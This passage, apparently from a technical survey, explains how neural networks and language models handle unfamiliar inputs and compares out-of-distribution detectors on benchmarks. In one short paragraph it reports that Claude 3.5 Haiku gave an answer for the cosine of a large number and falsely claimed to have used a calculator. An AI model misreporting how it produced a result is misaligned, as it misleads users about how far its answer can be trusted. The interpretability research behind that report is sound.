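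The theorem supports starting from ignorance, since a bat that nobody has recorded can still rank first if the reports support it. But it concerns reports about a single true world and does not cover the 2025 learner, which also spreads each example's effect to similar inputs. The theorem also assumes that the reports are independent, which is demanding. A camera that mistakes bats for birds in poor light will make the same mistake night after night, and more photographs will strengthen the wrong conclusion.

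### Where the rules come from

Traffic signs suit this approach because regulations already specify their colours and shapes. Few subjects have such a complete list, and an expert's rules can be wrong because of missing cases, just as a sample can. A naturalist from an island without bats might add the rule "only birds fly" with weight 0.8. The bat's grade would then fall to 0.2, and the system would rank it almost as low as a flying penguin.

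Missing rules cause the opposite problem. Suppose the surveyor adds a fourth feature, "has gills". Nobody has written a rule about gills, so minimum specificity gives a flying bird with gills grade 1. The system can't exclude an absurd combination until somebody thinks of it. The lower limits from the two-sided account would at least show that nobody has observed such an animal, but they would show the same for the bat.

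### Which likeness to use

Measuring likeness requires no rules, but it does require choosing features and deciding how much each one counts. With the three features in the survey, the bat is one feature away from both the flying bird and the dog. The flying penguin is one feature away from the flying bird and the ordinary penguin, and the flightless penguin that is not a bird is one feature away from the dog and the ordinary penguin. Distance to the nearest observed kind therefore ranks all three equally, even though a penguin that is not a bird makes no sense.

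Ranking the inputs by how many records differ from them in only one feature puts the bat first with 90, the flying penguin second with 71 and the flightless penguin that is not a bird last with 21. The naturalist would choose the same order, but the bat comes before the flying penguin only because the survey contained more dogs than penguins. A survey with 20 penguins and one dog would reverse them.

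Adding features also changes the result. If the surveyor records feathers and beaks too, a bat differs from a flying bird in three features, while a flying penguin still differs in one. Schwind and colleagues propose trying the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features and so would give feathers and beaks less weight once "bird" is known. But the correlations have to come from the training data, and an unseen kind of animal may not follow them.

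### Cost and scale

Grading a single input takes little computation, since the system only has to check which sentences the input violates, but other tasks are much harder. Kirchheim and colleagues prove that listing every combination their rules allow is intractable in general. Kuželka and colleagues (2015) show how to translate a Markov logic network into a possibilistic base that always gives the same most plausible conclusions, but the base can be exponentially larger than the network. They can keep the base small by limiting the evidence it has to handle, for example to a few facts at a time.

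For images, the greater difficulty is that the rules apply to concepts extracted by neural networks, which must also produce outputs for unfamiliar images. In one of Kirchheim and colleagues' examples, a network labelled an unrelated image "keep left" with 96% confidence. Other networks classified it as blue and circular, the colour and shape of a real "keep left" sign, and an extra network trained to recognise traffic signs classified it as genuine. The system did not reject the image because these outputs satisfied every rule.

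## What trained networks do with unfamiliar inputs

If a network trained only to label its inputs already responds differently to unfamiliar ones, an engineer may only have to measure that difference. Otherwise, the engineer has to add a density model, an ensemble, an output that can represent ignorance, or a list of rules. Results from image classifiers are mixed. In some experiments, confidence approaches 100% far from the training data, and in others, predictions move towards a cautious default.

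### Confidence far from the data

Suppose a classifier distinguishes eagles from swans by wingspan w and body length b, both in metres. Its logits are 2w for "eagle" and 4b for "swan", so the gap between them is 2w − 4b. Here are the softmax outputs for an eagle and for larger objects of the same proportions.

| Scale | Wingspan | Length | Logit gap | Probability of "eagle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
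| 1 | 2 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 | 69% |
| 2 | 4 m | 1.6 m | 1.6 | 83% |
| 5 | 10 m | 4 m | 4 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 20 m | 8 m | 8 | 99.97% |

The last row has roughly the dimensions of a glider. The classifier's confidence is low for a real eagle and close to 100% for the glider, because multiplying both measurements by ten also multiplies the logit gap by ten.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that deep networks with ReLU activations behave in much the same way. As long as the same ReLU units are active (have outputs above zero), the logits are a linear function of the input plus constants. There are finitely many patterns of active units, and each applies in a convex region, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

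A straight line outwards from the origin can't leave a convex region and later come back to it. With finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them, and from there the logit gaps grow steadily, as they do for the eagle. The theorem states that for almost every input x and every ε above 0, there is a scale α such that

highest class probability at αx ≥ 1 − ε

The proof's one condition on the weights is that no region's linear function treats two classes identically. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very mild. Dividing all the logits by a constant called the temperature, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not help. A temperature of 10 would reduce the glider's gap from 8 to 0.8, but an object ten times larger would again have a gap of 8.

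The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. A measurement in metres can, in principle, but pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tried the construction on images anyway, multiplying the pixel values of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. After they brought the pixels back into the valid range, each of the four networks they tested still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

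This behaviour comes from the architecture. A radial basis function network instead adds up bell curves centred on the training inputs. Far from all those inputs, every logit is close to 0, so each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior. Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to be uncertain about noise. This raised the median factor from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15 for digits, but it stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

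### Drift towards a constant

Ordinary pictures produce less extreme results. Hein and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network gave its top class an average probability of 95% on new CIFAR-10 images and 80% on SVHN house numbers. Its confidence on the house numbers was far too high, since they belong to none of its classes, but it was lower than on the CIFAR-10 images.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that such falls belong to a wider pattern. As inputs become more foreign, a network's predictions often approach the best prediction it could make without looking at the input at all. They call this the optimal constant solution:

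f\* = the constant f that minimises the average training loss

For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the constant is the share of each class in the training labels. A network trained on the animal survey to predict flight would drift towards 70%, because 70 of the 100 animals fly. A network that predicts a person's age as a bell curve would drift towards a wide curve centred on the average age.

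They tested this on seven sets of images, such as everyday objects, skin lesions and faces, and one set of Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred or noisy pictures, sketches of familiar objects, skin lesions from patients in other countries, and reviews by other customers. To measure how foreign each collection of unfamiliar inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. They then measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the constant. The more foreign the collection, the closer the predictions were to the constant. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

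Nearly all of these were covariate shifts, so the experiments concern the dog in the raincoat more than the fox.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the growing influence of biases, the constants each layer adds after multiplying its features by weights. In a trained network, the features of familiar inputs lie mostly along the few directions to which the weights respond strongly. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie less along them, so the products are smaller, and they shrink further from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When the researchers set the features near the end of a network to zero, the remaining biases produced almost exactly the optimal constant.

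Suppose the flight predictor adds a bias of 0.85 to the features' contribution, and softmax turns the sum into a probability of flight. The bias alone gives 70%. If a penguin's features contribute −4, the probability falls to 4%. It falls only to 61% for an unfamiliar animal whose features point the same way but contribute −0.4.

Their theory covers the simplified case of very deep and wide ReLU networks without biases in the hidden layers. Training pushes each layer of such a network to respond to a single direction. Features that don't align with this direction shrink almost to zero, which leaves the output close to the final bias. That bias depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary, so it approximates the optimal constant only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole data set.

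### When each pattern holds

The two results are compatible because they involve different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues enlarge an input while keeping its direction, so the network's features grow with it. Most of Kang and colleagues' shifts keep the pixel values in their usual range but disrupt the patterns that the network learned to detect, so the features shrink. Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions, in which the features grew.

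| Change to the input | Size of the features | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying it by ever larger numbers | grows | approaches certainty in one class |
| Rotating digits, adding noise to CIFAR-10 images | shrinks in later layers | drifts towards the constant |
| Altering digits deliberately to mislead the network | grows | moves away from the constant |
| Adding speckled "impulse" noise to faces | grows | moves away, towards higher ages |

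They suspect that the age network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, so it treated the speckles as evidence of old age. Blurring the same faces produced the expected drift. An input that looks strange to a person can thus still contain many of the features the network responds to. Such inputs are easy to find by searching. Hein and colleagues started from noise images and changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the network's confidence. Average confidence rose to 100% for all four ordinary networks.

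Even when the drift occurs, a prediction of 70% doesn't show whether an animal is unfamiliar, because it would also be correct for a well-studied kind of animal of which 70% fly. The drift also leads to cautious predictions only when the training labels are varied. If 99 of the 100 animals in the survey had flown, the network would have drifted towards 99% and made very confident predictions about unfamiliar animals.

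The output may also omit information that the network computed in earlier layers. Detectors that use both logits and internal features try to exploit this information. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) examined the intermediate layers of several pretrained vision models. The final layer was usually the best single layer for detecting OOD images. With CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures to captions, combining the final layer with selected earlier layers cut the average FPR@95 from 45.6% to 29.0% in one version. Transformers trained on labelled images gained very little, so the benefit depends on how the network was built and trained.

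### Features for known and unknown names

Large language models are trained on so much text that researchers can rarely establish that a name or question never occurred in it. They therefore use substitutes for unseen inputs, such as invented names, events after the training data ends, or facts the model fails to recall.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) mainly used failures of recall to identify unfamiliar names. They asked two versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. An "unknown" song may therefore have appeared in the training text many times without the model retaining anything about it.

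They then looked for traces of this difference inside the models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's internal state x, a long list of numbers, as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

For any one input, most of the activations a₁, a₂ and so on are 0, and researchers can often tell what an active direction represents. Ferrando and colleagues searched for directions that were active at the end of unknown names but not known ones, or the reverse, across all four types. The directions that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. The unknown-name direction was active for "Wilson Brown", a made-up basketball player, and for the misspelled "Michael Joordan". It was also active more often for the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, though some of those titles may have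 occurred in the data as ordinary phrases.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the experimenters added them to the model's internal state while it answered. They used the chat version of the smaller model and 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline nearly every question, as well as one about a famous player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name direction reduced them slightly, and in one case the model invented facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

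The autoencoders had learned these directions from the base models, before any chat training. Predicting text was therefore enough to produce an internal sign of familiarity, and chat training apparently linked this sign to declining to answer. The link is incomplete, since the model still leaned towards "yes" when Ferrando and colleagues asked it directly whether it was sure it knew an unknown name. Another direction, active just before an answer, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732, which is better than chance but leaves many errors undetected.

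### A default refusal and how it fails

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. In conversation with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "can't answer" features are suppressed and the model answers "basketball". They stay active for the unknown name "Michael Batkin", so the model declines to answer.

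With this arrangement, the model does not need to learn a separate response to every unfamiliar name, because the refusal stays in place for any name that fails to activate the known-name features. The refusal comes from later training. Without the conversation format, the same model continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

When Anthropic's researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model invented an answer, naming an apparently random sport and sometimes chess. The technical account, on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces a similar error that occurred without intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly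 enough. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

Karpathy's name was familiar, but the model didn't know the requested fact, so a detector of unfamiliar names would have accepted the question.

The account in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, although Ferrando and colleagues had managed something similar in Gemma. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

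### Evidence from 2026

Later work indicates that not all models decline by default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked language models about names ranging from widely recognised to obscure. Some models often declined when they did not recognise a name, while others produced a confident biography every time. The test measured only behaviour, so the models that never declined may have internal signs of unfamiliarity that do not affect their answers.

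*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that a model of classical Chinese had an internal signal that material was unfamiliar but rarely expressed uncertainty about it. The signal was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity was 1.21 times as high for fabricated events as for real ones at one stage of training, and 1.50 times as high at a later stage. Over the same period, the model expressed uncertainty in about 2% to 8% of its responses to unfamiliar material, with no upward trend. These figures come from only three tracked items, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit the finding that ordinary text prediction creates the signal and later training has to connect it to what the model says.

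Further training can strengthen that connection. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) studies fine-tuning meant to keep a model's answers within what it already knows. It tested the resulting models on questions about invented concepts and questions with false premises, which assume a relation that does not exist. False premises are a useful test because every name in the question may be familiar. Models trained with one method, Recall Rewrite, detected substantially more of the unanswerable questions of every type. They also declined to answer most often in a separate test of factual accuracy, so part of the method's success may reflect a general reluctance to answer.

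### Unfamiliar tasks

Most of this evidence concerns names and facts, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that the awareness they found may be specific to recalling facts. A task can be unfamiliar even if every word in it is common. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. The default refusal evidently did not stop it from guessing. It gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation inside the model, though their method could have missed one.

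*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) comes closer to testing unfamiliar tasks. It trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to tell valid reasoning from invalid, then tested them on argument structures absent from their training. On trials where the model's own answers were right half the time, no better than guessing, a probe was right 89.8% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.964. Some of this performance came from how plausible the candidate conclusions looked. In one comparison, a probe given only the conclusion reached an AUROC of 0.817, against 0.962 for a probe also given the matching premises.

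Internal signals can therefore carry over to forms of reasoning that the probe was not trained on. But the language model itself may have been trained on the held-out structures. The probe also detected invalidity rather than novelty, and both common and unfamiliar forms of argument can be valid or invalid.

Models describe themselves poorly, so asking one whether a task is beyond it is unreliable, though simpler than training probes. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with measurements of that behaviour, and found that the descriptions fitted other models about as well as the models that gave them. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), scores on a test of self-knowledge did not correlate with a model's overall ability or release date, though some models reached human-level scores when they could write out their reasoning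 before answering.

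## How out-of-distribution detectors work

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors compute a score from a trained classifier's logits or internal features, so an engineer can add one to a finished network. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, explain that this is the usual approach in practice because the best networks were trained on huge collections of images, some of them private, and few engineers could repeat the training. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, list two other families of detectors, one that uses generative models and one that uses the error in reconstructing an input.

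### Scores from the logits

Suppose a classifier has three classes: husky, malamute and cat. It produces logits of (10, 0, 0) for a photograph of a husky and (2, −8, −8) for an aeroplane. A third photograph shows a dog that could be a husky or a malamute, and its logits are (10, 10, 0). Three common scores use only these numbers, and a higher value means a more familiar image:

maximum softmax probability = the highest class probability

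maximum logit = the highest of z₁, …, z_K

negative energy = log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline in 2017. Hendrycks and others later proposed the maximum logit, and Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced the energy score in 2020.

| Image | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
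| husky | 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999 | 10 | 10.0001 |
| aeroplane | 2, −8, −8 | 0.9999 | 2 | 2.0001 |
| husky or malamute | 10, 10, 0 | 0.5000 | 10 | 10.69 |

The husky and the aeroplane have the same softmax probabilities because the gaps between their logits are the same, but each of their other two scores differs by 8. The softmax score also rejects the ambiguous dog before the aeroplane, although the dog belongs to a known class. The softmax score measures label uncertainty, which is a poor guide to familiarity when classes resemble each other. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that the maximum logit and the softmax score often perform alike on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but the maximum logit can do much better on ImageNet, which has 1,000.

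The three scores are related by a simple formula:

negative energy = maximum logit − log(maximum softmax probability)

When an ambiguous image and a clear one have the same maximum logit, the energy score rates the ambiguous one as more familiar. Their scores can't differ by more than log K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for ImageNet.

Liu and colleagues justified the energy score by treating the sum of exponentials as an unnormalised density, which would make the score a version of the density threshold that takes little compute. But ordinary training does not make the sum behave like a density, because the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 100 to all three logits for the aeroplane would greatly increase the sum without changing those probabilities. The score works when unfamiliar images happen to produce smaller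 features and therefore smaller logits, as in most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, and fails when they produce larger ones.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measures how much scores depend on label uncertainty. It compares OOD images separately with ImageNet images that the network classified correctly and with ones it misclassified, and reports AUROC averaged over 56 networks. GRAM, a 2020 method, checks whether correlations between features from many layers fall in their usual range.

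| Score | OOD against correctly classified images | OOD against misclassified images | Correct against misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM detects OOD images equally well in both comparisons, but it is no better than guessing at finding familiar images that the network misclassified. The softmax score is good at finding these errors but often fails to separate them from OOD images. An engineer who wants to catch every kind of error might still choose softmax, since misclassifying a familiar image can do as much harm as misclassifying an OOD one.

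### Distance from class averages

Just before its last layer, a network represents an image as a list of features, which the last layer combines into logits. This step can discard information. Suppose a network has four features, of which the first three equal the logits and the fourth has no effect on them. A fox could then have an unusual fourth feature but produce the same logits as the husky, (10, 0, 0), so no score based only on the logits could tell them apart.

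The Mahalanobis score, which Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the features. The engineer first averages the features φ(x) of the training images in each class c, which gives a mean μ_c. She then calculates one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means. The score is the distance to the nearest mean, measured relative to that variation:

d(x) = lowest value over all c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

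If the features are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each squared difference by that feature's variance and adding the results. A difference of 3 in the fourth feature then adds a lot to the total if that feature hardly varies across the training images.

ViM (virtual-logit matching), a 2022 method by Haoqi Wang and colleagues, combines features with logits. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures the length r of whatever part of an image's features lies outside them. It multiplies this residual by a constant α to make an extra logit for a virtual class, "none of the above":

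ViM score = exp(αr) / [exp(αr) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The constant α scales the residual so that the extra logit equals, on average, the maximum logit of the training images. In the example, the residual is the size of the fourth feature. If the residual averages 0.5 in training and the maximum logit averages 10, α is 20.

Suppose also that each class has a mean of 10 on its own feature and 0 on the others, and that the variance is 4 for each of the first three features and 0.4 for the fourth. A higher value of either score now means that the image is less like the training data.

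| Image | Features | Mahalanobis distance | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| husky | 10, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| fox | 10, 0, 0, 3 | 22.5 | nearly 1 |
| aeroplane | 2, −8, −8, 0.5 | 48.6 | 0.9997 |
| husky or malamute | 10, 10, 0, 0.5 | 25.6 | 0.33 |

Both scores flag the fox as out-of-distribution. The ambiguous dog has a larger Mahalanobis distance than the fox because its features lie far from both class means. Its ViM score is the lowest of the four inputs because two of its logits are high.

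The Mahalanobis score treats unseen inputs as having low density. It is equivalent to modelling the classes as bell curves of the same shape in feature space and rejecting images where even the nearest curve is low. Because the score uses the distance to a class mean, it also measures how closely an image resembles a typical member of that class. ViM combines weak evidence for every known class with the presence of features that were rare in training images.

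Jie Ren and colleagues proposed a relative version in 2021 to help with near-OOD inputs. It fits one more bell curve to all the training images together and subtracts the distance computed from that curve. The result is a ratio of two densities, like the complexity correction for generative models.

### The normalised Mahalanobis score

The original Mahalanobis score works very well on some networks and badly on others with similar accuracy. Müller and Hein trace this to variation in the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The score assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, in which case images of a class would have feature vectors of nearly equal length. In many networks the lengths vary far more than that, both within and between classes.

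Suppose a network has two features. Cat images average (10, 0), dog images average (0, 2), and the variation around these means is the same in every direction. A plain grey picture activates both features weakly and gives (0.5, 0.5), which is 1.6 from the dog mean. A cat image that activates the first feature strongly gives (12, 0), which is 2 from the cat mean. A detector that scores images by distance to the nearest class mean therefore ranks the grey picture as more familiar than the cat image.

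Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length 1 before calculating any means or distances. The cat picture then lies on the cat mean, at (1, 0), and the grey picture moves to (0.71, 0.71), about 0.77 from each class mean.

For the base-sized SwinV2, an image-recognition transformer, normalising the features lowered FPR@95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a hand-checked set of OOD images. The original score failed 10 of 17 tests with synthetic pictures such as noise and plain colours, while the normalised score passed all of them. Normalising helped 41 of 44 ImageNet networks, and two of the three exceptions had been trained in a way that already kept feature lengths regular.

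Normalising changes the coordinates and also discards information. This small change can halve the error, which supports Le Lan and Dinh's argument that a density score depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. Müller and Hein chose to normalise because the bell curves then fitted better, which they could check using only training images.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the feature vectors of the training images and scores a new image by the distance from its vector to the kth closest stored vector, usually after scaling each vector to unit length. It makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Yiyou Sun and colleagues introduced this version in 2022. Of these methods, it is closest to the view that a system should judge unseen inputs by their likeness to known cases.

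The choice of k affects which inputs count as familiar. Suppose we apply the rule to the 100 animals in the survey, using the three yes/no features without normalising them. With k = 1, an ordinary penguin has distance 0, since the survey contains one, and a bat has distance 1. With k = 20, the bat still has distance 1, because 70 flying birds and 20 dogs each differ from it in one feature. The penguin's twentieth-nearest record differs from it in two features, so its distance is 1.41. The detector would then reject the penguin before the bat, even though the survey includes a penguin and no bats. A larger k makes the detector less sensitive to odd records in the training data, but more likely to reject rare kinds of input.

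### Editing activations

Some detectors alter a network's features before computing a score. ReAct (2021) caps every activation at a fixed limit, chosen to be higher than most activations on training images. The idea is that OOD images sometimes produce a few abnormally large activations, which push up the logits. Suppose a logit is the sum of three activations. A husky produces (1, 1, 1), for a logit of 3, and a close-up of fabric produces (0.2, 0.2, 5), for a logit of 5.4. Capping at 1 leaves the husky's logit at 3 and reduces the fabric's to 1.4.

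ASH (2023) removes the weakest activations an image produces and rescales the rest, while SCALE rescales activations without removing any. Both methods then usually compute the energy score, so they share its assumption that inputs from known classes produce large logits. They also assume something about what activations normally look like, which depends heavily on how the network was trained.

### Training with outliers

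Other methods change the training itself. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, an engineer adds a collection of images that belong to none of the classes. The network learns to give these outliers equal probabilities for all classes:

loss = ordinary loss on labelled images − λ × average over outliers of [log p₁ + … + log p_K] / K

The constant λ sets the weight of the second part of the loss. Before this training, the aeroplane with logits (2, −8, −8) incurs an unweighted penalty of 6.67. The minimum is log 3, or about 1.10, when all three logits are equal. The method thus trains the network to be uncertain about the labels of unfamiliar images, which makes the maximum softmax probability a more sensible score. However, the loss has no term for unfamiliar images that differ from the outliers.

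*AOE* (2026) reports AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and includes NPOS for comparison. NPOS generates artificial outliers from the network's own features and needs no extra images.

| OOD images | Outlier exposure | NPOS |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 0.999 | 0.813 |
| SVHN | 0.844 | 0.924 |
| Textures | 0.822 | 0.856 |
| MNIST | 0.807 | 0.733 |
| Places365 | 0.784 | 0.779 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.767 | 0.754 |

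Outlier exposure is almost perfect on TinyImageNet but only slightly better than NPOS on CIFAR-10, probably because the training outliers resembled TinyImageNet, as they usually do for this benchmark. On house numbers and textures, NPOS's artificial outliers worked better than the real ones. An average over the six collections would hide these differences.

### Lists of negative labels

CLIP, a model trained to match images to captions, can classify images without training on the classes. It computes the cosine similarity between an image and each of several phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", with higher values for better matches. Maximum concept matching (MCM) divides these similarities by a small temperature τ, applies softmax and takes the highest probability. MCM is thus the softmax score with class names in place of a trained last layer.

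Suppose the classes are cat and dog, and an image of a fox has a similarity of 0.25 to "dog" and 0.22 to "cat". With the temperature τ set to 0.01, MCM gives "dog" a score of 95%.

NegLabel, a 2024 method, adds a long list of negative labels, words that name none of the classes. The score is the share of the total that falls on the class names:

score = sum over class names of exp(s/τ) / sum over class names and negative labels of exp(s/τ)

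where s is the image's similarity to each phrase. If the list includes "fox" and its similarity is 0.30, the score falls to 0.7% and the detector rejects the image. But NegLabel picks the words from the WordNet database that are least similar to the class names, and "fox" is rather similar to "dog". If the only negative label were "fern", with a similarity of 0.15, the fox would score 99.996%.

Distant words also cause errors when there are enough of them. With 10,000 negative labels at a similarity of 0.15 each, a photograph of a dog with similarities of 0.25 and 0.22 to the two class names would score only 70%. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, found such cases in ImageNet, and others in which a single negative label matched the image better than the correct class name did. One photograph of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns,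 better than it matched "triceratops".

Xu and colleagues explain that NegLabel compares words with words, although CLIP learned to compare words with images. Their method, InterNeg, compares each candidate word with the average training image of every class. It considers only words that are further from each class's images than the class's own name is. During use, it also turns images it rejects with high confidence into extra negative labels, so the same image can receive different scores depending on which images came before it. They report that, compared with earlier methods, InterNeg lowers FPR@95 by 3.47% on the four OOD collections traditionally used with ImageNet and raises AUROC by 5.50% on near-OOD images.

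Another method, EOE, prompts a language model for classes that could be confused with the known ones. For "dog", it could well produce "fox". All these lists add knowledge about what exists beyond the training data, but they are also guesses about what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

### Benchmarks

Many researchers test detectors on OpenOOD, a public collection of data sets and code. For networks trained on ImageNet, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) lists SSB-hard and NINCO as OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as its far-OOD sets. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports OpenOOD results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 200-class version of ImageNet and the full ImageNet, for which it uses three architectures.

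Near and far sets can give very different impressions of one detector. Müller and Hein applied Mahalanobis++ to a ConvNeXtV2 network and got these rates of wrongly accepted images:

| OOD set | Type | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 46.9% |
| NINCO | near | 22.4% |
| Textures | far | 26.5% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 7.8% |
| iNaturalist | far | 1.3% |

Textures is labelled "far" and NINCO "near", but Textures was harder, so these labels do not reliably predict difficulty. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead use CLIP to measure the distances between data sets, and sort them into three groups by distance. By this measure, the house numbers in SVHN are at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from TinyImageNet.

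OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" test, which counts altered pictures of known classes, such as drawings or blurred photographs, as in-distribution. A detector scores lower on this test if it rejects them. On the standard test, it can score higher by detecting a difference in style if the OOD images happen to come from a different kind of source.

### Contaminated test sets

Many OOD test sets contain images that are not OOD. For example, a texture collection may include a photograph of a honeycomb, which is an ImageNet class. Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein examined the popular sets in 2023, found known classes in them, and built the NINCO test set to avoid the problem. Müller and Hein give the same warning about most of the sets in OpenOOD.

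Good detectors look worse when the OOD test set is contaminated with images of known classes. If such images make up 20% of the set, a detector that accepts 95% of them will have an FPR@95 of at least 19%, even if it rejects every other image. A detector could lower its FPR@95 by rejecting known-class images that it should accept.

The in-distribution data also has errors. An earlier estimate put the labelling error rate in ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set at about 6%. A team that relabelled all the images could not assign 2,597 of them to any class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined those images using reverse image search and AI models, and required annotators to agree.

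| Verdict | Images |
|---|---|
| Shows something that has no ImageNet class | 655 |
| Shows an ImageNet class after all | 962 |
| Too ambiguous to decide | 980 |

The 655 images became a new OOD test set. One, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. Because the images come from ImageNet, a detector is less likely to recognise them by a difference in style.

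Detectors do badly on these images. The best result for a network trained on ImageNet labels was an FPR@95 of 64.4%, from relative Mahalanobis++ with DINOv3, a very large pretrained vision model. A ResNet-50 with its best detector had an FPR@95 of 80.2%. Vision-language models did no better when they used class names alone, and one accepted 87.0% of the images even with its best scoring method. No combination of model and detector in the study had an FPR@95 below 51%.

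These images are unusually difficult because each had already misled the people who built ImageNet. More than half show a close relative of the class in the original label, such as another breed or a related species. The results therefore reflect performance on the hardest cases a detector will meet, not on typical photographs. With only 655 images, the sampling error on a figure like 64.4% is nearly 4 percentage points either way, and DINOv3's best detector led its second-best by only 2.8 points.

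### Current results

Müller and Hein's comparison covers 44 ImageNet networks of many architectures. The table gives FPR@95 in per cent, averaged over OpenOOD's five sets. EVA-02 is a large transformer with extensive pretraining. "Augreg" is a carefully chosen mixture of image alterations and training constraints. The two ResNet-50 networks share an architecture, but the one in the second column was trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

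| Score | EVA-02 | SwinV2 | ViT-L, augreg | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, contrastive | Average of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 27.0 | 43.4 | 40.2 | 72.0 | 54.0 | 52.7 |
| Maximum logit | 24.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 75.8 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| Energy | 22.6 | 35.5 | 29.4 | 95.9 | 47.3 | 53.0 |
| Energy with ReAct | 22.4 | 30.9 | 25.0 | 99.4 | 42.1 | 51.0 |
| ASH | 91.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 80.3 | 40.6 | 90.7 |
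| Nearest neighbours | 25.8 | 40.0 | 50.6 | 67.8 | 47.0 | 48.9 |
| ViM | 18.0 | 35.7 | 23.6 | 53.1 | 72.0 | 41.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 19.7 | 41.6 | 21.0 | 49.5 | 95.5 | 42.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 17.7 | 26.7 | 23.9 | 52.0 | 44.5 | 34.9 |

The best detector in the study accepted 17.7% of OOD images, or more than one in six. On NINCO alone, the lowest rate was 18.4%, from Mahalanobis++ with the large ConvNeXtV2. Energy, treated in many papers as a standard improvement on softmax, was no better than softmax on average.

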